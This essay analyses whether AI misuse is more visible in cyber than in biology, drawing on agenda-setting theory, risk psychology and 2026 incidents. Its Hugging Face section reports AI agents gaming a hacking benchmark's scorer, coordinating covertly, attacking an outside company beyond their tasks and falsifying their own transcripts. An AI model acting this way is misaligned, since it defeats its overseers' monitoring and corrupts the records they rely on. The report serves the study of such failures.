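# How Visible AI Misuse Is in Cyber and in Biology, and Whether Visibility Explains Policy Attention

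## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and find flaws in it. They can also explain laboratory protocols and suggest why an experiment failed. People can misuse these abilities to help them break into computers or make biological weapons, and governments have to decide how much effort each danger deserves.

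In 2026 hacking overtook biology in the attention it drew from AI policymakers, at least in the United States. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could discover and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). SecureBio is a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities. Its August 2026 essay, *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, credits Mythos with pushing cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda.

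AI misuse in cyber may get more policy attention than misuse in biology because it is easier to see. Hacking leaves victims and computer logs, and hacking ability can be scored on tests. Someone who asks a chatbot about a virus and then goes into a laboratory leaves few traces, and most of those look like ordinary science. If visibility explains why cyber came first, the greater attention is poor evidence that cyber is the greater danger.

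### Three claims in one

The explanation bundles together three claims:

- Outsiders can observe AI misuse more easily in cyber than in biology.
- That difference raised the attention policymakers paid to cyber.
- The attention is therefore out of step with the relative danger of the two risks.

Observability is the likelihood that outsiders learn that a misuse happened, what harm it did, that it was deliberate, and what part AI played. The visibility gap is the difference in observability between cyber and biology. Policy attention is the time, text and action that governments and legislatures give to a risk. Relative danger compares the two risks by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity.

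Even if AI misuse is more visible in cyber than in biology, that difference may not explain the policy attention. Governments already had staffed and funded cyber agencies before capable models arrived, and Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back was news in its own right. If visibility did draw the attention, cyber may still have deserved it, since a risk that harms people every week is visible partly because it is large.

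The claim about danger is the hardest to check. Suppose one hazard kills a thousand people every year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected toll of a thousand deaths a year, but the second kills no one in almost every year, so anyone estimating its probability needs more evidence than the record of past deaths.

For biological weapons, that record is thin and puzzling. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) reported from a biosecurity workshop that the near-total absence of military or terrorist use has no good explanation. Technical barriers seem low, and adversaries' intentions remain poorly understood. It is hard to say with much confidence whether AI removes whatever has kept attacks rare if nobody knows what that is.

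### Two versions of the argument

SecureBio's essay argues that biological capability risk is "harder to observe, measure, and understand than cyber risk" because of what a model can do by itself in each field. In cyber, a model can identify a vulnerability, write the code to exploit it and operate directly inside digital systems, so a gain in ability has an immediate effect. In biology, the user still has to acquire materials, get access to equipment and carry out the work. SecureBio infers that there is probably no single clear point at which a model becomes dangerous in biology. It expects a spectrum of increasing help, and warns that policymakers may fail to foresee what should count as dangerous and when it will arrive.

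This is good support for the visibility gap, but the event that SecureBio credits with changing US policy was a display of capability, and its account of that event mentions no victims. The difference between cyber and biology that mattered politically may therefore have been how easily people can measure what a model can do, more than how easily they can spot misuse. SecureBio argues that biology needs preparation before a similar shock, but never that cyber got more attention than it deserved. It has a stake in this argument because it builds biological tests for AI models and recommends that policymakers give independent evaluators meaningful access to those models.

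Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a related point early in 2026 in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. She said cybersecurity researchers have a "huge sample size" of successful and failed attacks to study, while biology has had fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. With so few cases, researchers struggle to tell whether a lack of knowledge stops people from using biological weapons, and therefore whether a chatbot that supplies that knowledge changes the risk much.

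Batalis says attacks are rare, which is different from saying they are hidden. If attacks are rare because few people attempt them, the empty record is accurate, and a government that gives biology less time may be responding sensibly to it. If many people are making attempts that nobody notices, the record is misleading. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case. But failed attempts and small incidents can escape notice far more easily than mass deaths can, so there is a limit to how much could be hidden.

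### From an AI answer to harm

The *cyberattack chain* is the usual name for the steps of an intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of evidence on AI risks, describes a version in which attackers look for targets and weaknesses, develop and deploy their tools, maintain their access, and then carry out their goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems. AI can help at several of these steps. Cyber is unusual because the working code a model produces can itself be the tool.

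A cyber intruder has to operate on someone else's machines, which commonly record log-ins, connections and changes to files, so the evidence collects in the same place as the harm. Investigators can then publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a malicious domain or a file's signature, and other defenders can search their own systems for them. But a victim who has poor logs, or never reads them, may learn nothing.

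An AI answer about biology, by contrast, starts out as text or a digital design. A CSET explainer from around the time of the October 2023 US executive order on AI noted that such designs are predictions and cause no physical harm until someone produces them. Getting from the answer to harm takes materials, equipment, skilled laboratory work, testing and finally release. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes AI policy on this basis, arguing that risk assessments should cover materials, skills and facilities along the whole "biorisk chain" instead of only the information a model contains.

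People disagree about how much protection the physical steps still give. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* accepts that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment remains a barrier, but says these barriers are weakening, partly because some suppliers do not screen their customers' orders and because insiders already have access. The number of steps has mixed effects on visibility. Each extra step gives a supplier or a colleague another chance to notice something odd, but most of the steps are also routine work for biologists, which can make misuse harder to spot.

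That ambiguity is the problem of dual use, where the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Cyber has the same problem, since a program that finds a software flaw for an attacker will also find it for someone trying to fix it. In biology, even the scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic also disclosed five of its own biology cases in that publication, and Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported the company's caution that intent is difficult to determine.

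Even a clearly malicious user might have managed without AI. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. If 10 in 100 novices complete a task using the web and 15 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is five percentage points, however impressive the model's answers looked. An uplift study measures this by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not.

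Writers on cyber and biology do not always use this term for the same measurement. In its cyber investigations, Anthropic uses it for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. A single real attack has no comparison group, so the investigator has to estimate what the attacker would have achieved without AI, and two careful investigators could reach different estimates from the same logs.

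### Four questions about what outsiders can see

A misuse can be visible in some ways and hidden in others. It helps to ask four narrower questions about visibility, because cyber and biology differ much more on some than on others.

| Question | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone see the attempt? | Often, if the target keeps and checks its logs | Seldom; preparation happens in private and resembles normal research |
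| Does anyone see the harm? | Usually with extortion or outages; spying can stay hidden for a long time | Almost certainly in a large outbreak, though often late; a small or failed release may pass unnoticed |
| Does anyone recognise the cause as deliberate? | Usually, once investigators find an intruder | Uncertain; a release can look like a natural outbreak |
| Does anyone know AI's part? | Seldom from the victim's evidence alone | Seldom from the outbreak alone |

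Cyber and biological misuse differ most in visibility at the attempt stage. Hackers have to approach their target, whereas someone preparing a biological weapon can work for months without going near a victim. An order for synthetic DNA is one of the few points at which an outsider could notice, because the supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. However, according to the Belfer Center, existing US screening frameworks do not create binding rules for all private suppliers, so some suspicious orders may go unrecognised.

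Biological harm can be more visible than cyber harm. By March 2020 the virus that causes COVID-19 had reached nearly every country, and no cyberattack has been as hard to overlook. A spy who copies a ministry's email, by contrast, tries to keep anyone from finding out. But the Belfer Center observes that health systems often identify a biological threat only after it has begun to spread. A government that waits for visible biological harm before acting could therefore be too late to prevent it.

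People who see an outbreak also learn little about its cause. Anthropic gives the example of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that already circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Even written evidence of intent may not establish the cause. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst wrote a letter urging the use of smallpox-infected blankets against Native Americans. About a hundred people died in the Ohio Country that year, but Transformer notes that it remains unclear how many died because of the plan and how many caught smallpox from other outbreaks. An intruder's software on a company's servers leaves less doubt that someone acted deliberately, although investigators may still disagree about who put it there.

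People most easily skip the question of whether AI played a part, and it weakens the first claim more than the familiar contrast suggests. A victim can know every detail of a break-in without knowing whether a model wrote the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution to AI, since a rise in attacks could have unrelated causes and a rise in *observed* attacks could reflect better detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims notice 90% of AI-assisted intrusions and recognise all of those as deliberate, but can establish AI's role in only 10% of the cases they notice. Then only 9% of AI-assisted intrusions would be known to involve AI, even though victims noticed most of them.

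How visible misuse is also depends on the observer. Governments classify much of the relevant biological data, especially on how states use AI, and evaluators withhold some test results because publishing them might help an attacker. An official with a security clearance may therefore know about biological programmes that are hidden from journalists and most legislators. If such officials set the agenda, a gap in public visibility would explain less about policy than it seems to.

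AI companies can also look for misuse by examining users' requests. Anthropic argues that this gives them insight into real-world use that even governments lack. They don't have this insight into open-weight models, which people can download and run where the developer cannot monitor them. Hackers who use such a model still have to enter somebody else's network, where a defender may catch them. A person who uses one to plan laboratory work doesn't have to take a similar step, so unless a supplier or colleague becomes suspicious, the first outsider to notice anything may be a doctor who sees a patient with an unusual illness.

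## Theory: why visible risks win attention, and how to test it

Agencies, academics, companies and campaigners send officials far more information about risks than they can read, so a problem reaches a government's agenda only if somebody with power picks it out. Political scientists have studied how that happens, often in fields such as health, transport and disaster relief, and psychologists have studied how people judge likelihood. Both lines of work suggest that visible risks have an advantage. But that advantage sometimes goes to rare catastrophes rather than everyday losses, so it doesn't automatically favour cyber.

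### How problems reach the agenda

Much of the political science starts from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes his framework as an account of policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon divided the process into three "streams": problems, policy proposals, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. An issue is most likely to advance when the streams meet, meaning that officials have noticed a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political moment suits it.

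Officials notice some problems through indicators, which are figures tracked over time. The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of opioid deaths, which US doctors began to report in growing numbers in the early 2000s. The chapter adds that governments ignore many such changes, and that interest groups and agencies use the figures to promote ideas they already favour. Officials notice other problems through focusing events, which are sudden, rare and heavily covered in the media.

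Indicators work well for a risk that produces many small events. Someone can count this year's intrusions, compare them with last year's and show a committee the increase. A risk that produces rare, large events leaves nothing to count between disasters, so on Kingdon's account it gets policy attention only after a focusing event, unless someone finds a substitute measure such as a test score.

Kingdon also found that crises matter more in some fields than in others. Mowl, in a student summary for an MIT course, reports that transport policy was more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because transport crises concentrate their effects. A plane crash kills many people at once, while most patients die one at a time. By the same logic, small intrusions spread over thousands of victims could get less attention than their total harm deserves.

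In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event more strictly than everyday usage does. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and officials and the public must learn of it at about the same time. Routine break-ins are too common to qualify. A large biological attack would do enormous harm, but it might also fit the definition poorly, because an outbreak can spread for weeks before anyone suspects that it was deliberate.

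An event with no victims can count as a focusing event, because the definition includes events that reveal greater harm. A company's announcement that its model can break into well-defended software could therefore qualify, and so could a convincing demonstration in biology.

*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by Baumgartner and Jones, addresses the timing of attention. It describes American policy as stable for long periods and then changing suddenly. Medicare, the public health insurance programme created in 1965, for example, did not come out of a series of small adjustments. Negative feedback keeps policy stable because established agencies and interest groups push back against small departures from the usual arrangement. With positive feedback, each change encourages the next, as when legislators' discussion of an issue leads journalists to cover it and the coverage prompts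 more discussion among legislators.

On this account, a frequent risk produces many small events that have little effect on attention for years, until one of them sets off a jump. A rare risk gets almost no attention and then a great deal. In both cases, the size of the jump is a poor guide to the size of the event that triggered it. Baumgartner and Jones's work therefore makes the sudden rise in attention to cyber in 2026 unsurprising, but it can't show that visibility caused the rise, because a real growth in danger or an organised campaign could also have set it off.

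Attention also does not guarantee action. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention can lurch to a new problem, while policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are willing and able to solve it. Specialists may therefore need to prepare a solution before policymakers take an interest. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise treats an idea as successful only once a government has chosen it over the alternatives and formally adopted it. On this view, SecureBio's call to prepare before a biological shock makes sense, because officials who turn to biology in a panic will probably choose whatever proposal is ready.

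### Why visible risks seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

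The shortcut usually works because common things tend to come to mind more easily. It fails when something other than frequency, such as publicity, makes examples easy or hard to recall. When a risk produces many small events, people will at least know that it is real, but they may still misjudge how bad it could get. Tversky and Kahneman cite research on flood plains in which the managers treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Likewise, seeing a hundred moderate cyberattacks may not help an official imagine a catastrophic one.

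Availability could make the risk of a rare, large biological event seem either too small or too large. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people have no examples of an event, they build stories that lead to it, and consider it unlikely if no plausible story comes to mind. If one story is especially compelling, people may overestimate the event's likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman mention people who worry more about accidental nuclear war after seeing one in a film. After COVID-19, people can easily imagine a pandemic, but it is harder to imagine how a particular person would cause one with help from a chatbot.

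The letter-K task is very different from writing AI policy. Governments employ analysts partly to correct this sort of error, but Viscusi and Gayer give a series of examples of government policies that also showed behavioural and political biases.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a mental shortcut used by individuals can shape a national mood. Its example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Suppose three residents become convinced that the site is spreading cancer. A fourth, who has no information of her own, believes them because she assumes they can't all be wrong. This is an *informational cascade*. Another resident has doubts but keeps quiet to avoid seeming callous, so the next person to arrive hears only alarm. His silence contributes to a *reputational cascade*. An *availability cascade* combines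 the two, and the claim seems more plausible each time someone repeats it.

As a result, the same facts can support very different levels of concern. Kuran and Sunstein note that nuclear power was widely accepted in France while it frightened many Americans. One risk may be tightly regulated while people treat another, which experts consider equivalent, as "part of normal life". A risk with many small events provides constant material for a cascade, but people may also get used to it. For a rare large risk, a single case or a sufficiently frightening story might be enough to start a cascade.

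Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for the activists, officials, companies and others who promote cascades by drawing attention to selected dangers. They do this to advance an agenda, which may be selfish or public-spirited. Kuran and Sunstein think these campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss a neglected problem, and sometimes do great harm. Sunstein (2005) adds in *Precautions against What* that nobody can take precautions against everything, because precautions create hazards of their own. So people guard against only some risks, and availability often determines which ones, regardless of how large those risks are.

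### Illustration: what an empty record rules out

To work out how common a type of misuse could be when the public record shows no cases, suppose that incidents happen at a rate of λ per year, outsiders detect each one with probability d, and they watch for T years. If the rate is steady and the incidents are independent, the number observed follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of λdT, so the probability of observing none is e^(−λdT).

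To get a 95% upper limit on λ, set that probability to 5%. Then λdT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and the limit is:

λ ≈ 3 / (dT)

If observers see no incidents in three years and their chance of detecting each one is 90% (d = 0.9), the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.1 incidents a year. If their chance is only 10% (d = 0.1), the limit is 10 a year, so they can't rule out a rate nine times as high.

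If outsiders are counting *AI-assisted* attacks, d has to include the chance of establishing that AI was used, so it can be low even when victims notice nearly every attack. Nobody knows d for biological misuse, so the formula is more useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on an assumption about detection than for estimating the true rate.

Good detection doesn't help much with the rarest events. Nearly everyone would notice an attack that killed a million people, so let d equal 1. After three years without such an attack, the upper limit on the rate is still one a year. Excluding a rate above 1% a year would take 300 years without one. Earlier history helps only if the rate has stayed roughly the same, and people who worry about AI think it may have changed. For mass-casualty attacks, the short period with capable AI is a bigger problem than low visibility.

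### Illustration: frequent small losses and a rare large one

As an invented example, suppose that cyberattacks cause 100 losses a year of $10 million each, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a biological attack costing $1 trillion.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 100 × $10 million = $1 billion | 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion |
| Chance of ten years with no loss | Practically zero | 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% |
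| Most likely damage recorded after ten years | $10 billion | $0 |

Biology's expected loss is ten times that of cyber, but after ten years a government that ranks risks by recorded damage will most likely put cyber first. By then it will also have had about a thousand cyber incidents to learn from.

Those ten quiet years are only weak evidence about whether the ranking is right. If the yearly chance of the biological attack were 0.1%, the two risks would have the same expected loss, and the probability of a quiet decade would be about 99%. If the yearly chance were 1%, the biological risk would have ten times the expected loss of the cyber risk, and the probability of a quiet decade would be about 90%. A quiet decade is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

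The example makes biology the larger risk by assumption. It also leaves out large cyber disasters. Adding a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar cyberattack raises the expected cyber loss to $11 billion, slightly more than biology's. Anyone who uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that biology deserves more attention has to defend the probabilities behind it.

### Acting on thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

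They also describe how the evidence for the two risks differed in 2025. For cyber, AI companies' security analyses showed criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations. For biology, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests *could not rule out* that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) called those safeguards precautionary in an October update. So companies, at least, were prepared to act on biology without a visible incident.

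People who want more evidence before governments act have a reasonable worry about bad rules. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado wrote in the same year that new regulation should wait until people understand AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This is close to the idea of uplift. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Kuran and Sunstein's work gives this position some support, because demanding evidence is one of the few defences against a cascade of alarm over a minor risk.

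Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence is easier to meet for some risks than for others. Some impacts are hard to study, so a government that relies on existing evidence will tend to neglect them. Other impacts have never happened. The paper cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it broke apart on the tenth. Companies also hold much of the evidence and may not publish it. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

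Their solution depends on distinguishing two types of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments.

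The two camps are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and complain mainly that it gave regulators no particular role in these measures. They also point out that five of the seventeen authors in Bommasani's group had industry ties that their article didn't originally disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

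In biology, process rules would leave a large part of the problem unsolved. Registration and outside assessments would help governments understand what models can do, but would be much less useful for detecting someone trying to make a weapon in a private laboratory with a model downloaded months earlier.

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that absence of evidence does count when detection is good. Suppose a misuse happens either twice a year or once in ten years, and three years pass with no observed case. If outsiders detect 90% of cases, this result is about 170 times as likely under the lower rate. If they detect 10%, it is less than twice as likely. "We would have seen it by now" may therefore be an excellent argument about successful extortion attacks but a very weak one about failed attempts to grow a pathogen.

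Challenger is a different case. Everyone would have seen an explosion, so better visibility would not have helped the engineers who took comfort from the record of nine successful launches. They were reading too much into a small sample. Even with perfect detection, nine successes rule out, at the 95% level, only failure rates above about 28% per launch.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts that differ between cyber and biology: how likely outsiders are to detect a case, how long they have been watching, and whether better evidence will arrive before serious harm occurs. The rest is about how much harm a mistaken policy would do. A mistaken reporting rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a mistaken ban could hold back medical research for years, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule.

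### Four explanations for the same attention

Visibility is one of at least four explanations for why cyber overtook biology on the AI policy agenda, and several could be partly right.

| Explanation | What should raise attention | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Incidents, test results and announcements that outsiders can see, even if specialists learn nothing new from them | A risk rises up the agenda with no visible event behind it |
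| Relative danger | New evidence of greater expected harm, including secret evidence that only officials see | Attention stays on the risk that well-informed specialists consider smaller |
| Political fit and ease of action | Existing agencies, laws and proposals that suit the risk, and a government whose aims it serves | Governments take up a risk for which they have no tools and no political use |
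| Organised expert advocacy | Specialists with money, staff and access to officials | Attention comes before the advocates do, or goes to risks that they neglect |

If visibility is the main cause, policy attention should closely follow public events, and attention to biology should rise quickly after a biological event as prominent as those in cyber. Officials with access to secret information should be less affected than legislators who rely on the news. If relative danger is the main cause, attention should shift when well-informed people change their estimates of the danger, whether or not the public hears about it. That prediction is hard to test because published estimates are few and uncertain.

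Political fit depends partly on what a government can conveniently do. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that US policy on AI security has followed what officials can count. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 cited biological and cyber dangers among its concerns, but its rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Computing power is easy to measure and fits the way agencies already enforce export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended such controls to the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models. Within four months, under a new president, it said it would withdraw the rule because it burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie say the debate easily turned to trade and competitiveness because officials had never clearly defined the harm they wanted to prevent.

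Their evidence concerns computing power, so it doesn't show that convenience favours cyber over biology. Cyber has established agencies and a large security industry, but biology has some convenient points of control too. A company that makes synthetic DNA has a known address and a list of customers, whereas hacking software can be copied in seconds. If convenience matters, governments with different institutions should respond differently to the same event.

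Fit also depends on values. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised Sunstein's approach to risk for overlooking that regulation also endorses one contested vision of society over another. An administration that dislikes regulating business but cares about foreign hackers might take up AI-enabled hacking as a national security issue and have less interest in rules for laboratories, even if it judged the probabilities of both risks correctly.

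Advocacy is the hardest of the four to separate from visibility, because advocates try to make risks visible. But advocacy can draw attention to a risk before any incident occurs. If officials adopt proposals that specialists had already published, and no incident is in the news, advocacy is the better explanation. If they adopt the same proposals a week after a widely reported attack, the attack and the earlier preparation probably both mattered, as Kingdon would expect. The size of the advocates' budgets would be a poor test, since Kuran and Sunstein argue that a weaker side can win through good timing and well-chosen examples.

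### When a demonstration is also evidence

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made AI hacking much more visible. Many officials probably also learned from it that models could do new things. The visibility and danger explanations therefore predict the same rise in attention on the same date, so counting speeches or bills before and after the announcement can't distinguish them.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that current models can carry out a certain kind of attack, and a demonstration raises this to 95%. Her estimate of the expected harm should rise almost fivefold. If she then spends five times as long on the problem, she may be responding sensibly to the evidence. If she spends fifty times as long, publicity looks like part of the reason, but we can't be certain because there is no agreed formula for how much attention a given level of danger deserves.

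Some cases could help to separate the visibility explanation from the danger explanation. When a company repeats an established result with more publicity, specialists learn little, so a further jump in attention would support the visibility explanation. When a company privately briefs officials on a new result, they learn about the danger without any public event, so any change in their behaviour would support the danger explanation. There are few such cases, and private briefings are usually not disclosed. Researchers could also check whether forecasters changed their estimates nearly as much as politicians changed their priorities.

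Comparing a cyber demonstration with a biological one is even harder. A researcher can have a model break into a real program on a test machine, which is very nearly the dangerous act itself. Nobody can responsibly have a model help produce a dangerous pathogen, so a biological test has to use a safe substitute. This makes the biological result less dramatic and weaker as evidence. If it gets less attention, officials may have overlooked it, or they may have correctly judged that it proved less.

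Companies also choose what to announce. If they publicise the results that worry them most, visibility depends partly on danger, and publicity and attention would be strongly linked even if officials cared only about danger.

The kind of attention each risk gets may be more informative than the amount. A government has reason to regulate a danger it is fairly sure about, and to fund better evidence on a possibly enormous danger it is unsure about. Officials who set priorities by danger rather than visibility could therefore reasonably give cyber more regulation and biology more research money. Giving biology neither regulation nor research money would be harder to defend.

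## Incidents in the world: what victims and investigators have found

In 2026 two large hacking incidents involving AI became public within days because the victims announced them. People have usually taken longer to recognise the release of a disease, in one case more than a decade. These delays are good evidence for the visibility gap, but the details of AI's involvement in the hacking were less clear. One victim could tell that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and people still disagree about how much AI mattered in the other incident.

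### How hacking comes to light

Some attackers have to reveal their attacks. A gang that locks a company's files can't collect a ransom until it tells the company what it has done. Others cause outages that customers notice, or publish stolen data to put pressure on the victim. The law also requires some victims to report breaches. In the European Union, for example, a company normally has 72 hours to notify a regulator after learning of a breach of personal data. Security firms then examine the attackers' software and publish reports, which help other defenders and advertise the firms.

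These routes reveal break-ins much more reliably than they reveal AI's part in them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through the company's internal systems and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from false ones, had linked the warning signs.

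Hugging Face was already confident that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It described many thousands of separate actions coming from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. But it didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which at first didn't know this either. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

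METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what the agents were trying to do. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

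OpenAI had been running the agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 eventually joined in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the hacking. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each string, so they tried to fool it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that doing so was outside their assigned tasks.

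No human attacker misused a model here. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never meant to release. The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of AI misuse, and including it would overstate what criminals are doing with AI.

The incident is still useful evidence about what a victim can see. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and worked out that AI agents were behind it within days. It wrote about an "attacker" because it couldn't tell from its logs that nobody had ordered the attack. It could recognise AI because the agents did everything themselves, at a scale and speed few human teams could match. A criminal who asks a chatbot for one piece of code and runs it by hand leaves no such pattern. If hackers give agents more of their work, AI's part in cyberattacks may become easier to see.

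The victim also noticed before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems and could have read their reasoning. OpenAI had the evidence, but its monitoring did not alert anyone to it.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts by making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsification was all small in scale, but it matters for cyber's reputation as the field with good evidence, because logs are less useful if an intruder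 can rewrite them.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the large cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft would have been hard to hide because Binance had to suspend customer deposits and withdrawals. On 30 October, the company disclosed the size of the loss in its *Security Incident Update* and said that it and its partners had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen money. That weekend, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI also published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen funds so that other companies could block them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

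People started blaming AI before Binance had published its findings. On 30 October, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a prediction by the commentator Eric Schiffer that a wave of AI hacking would follow. A few days later, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in an interview that AI was "making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) predicted that his comment would soon come up in legislative hearings.

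In Binance's own account, published on 3 November, AI had a smaller and more unusual role. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the hack began in June, when an employee trying to install a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program instead. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that built its cryptocurrency wallets. In September one of the hackers posed as a recruiter and gave another engineer a coding assignment that contained malicious software. In October they used that engineer's computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools.

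AI was involved in several unrelated ways. In June an advertisement for an AI product was the bait, but the product itself did nothing in the attack, and an advertisement for any other popular program might have worked as well. In October the hackers used the victim's own AI tool against it. Landymore wonders whether they also used AI to generate the personal photos and videos that made the recruiter convincing, but says this is unclear from Binance's report.

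Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the Jerusalem Post that the hackers used the internal tool on 20 October to help them reach two more engineers' computers (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He thinks only this step was new, and said of the others that "none of it required a model".

Segal and Zhao could both be right. Segal disputes that the hackers needed AI, while Zhao's remark is about how much easier AI makes hacking in general. Hackers who could have written a fake job offer by hand may still have saved days by using a chatbot. Each also has something to gain, since Zhao's explanation makes the exchange he founded look less careless and Segal's company sells software that scans video calls for suspicious activity. Segal's version is better supported, because he can point to particular steps in Binance's account, and nothing in that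 account establishes that the hackers used a model of their own.

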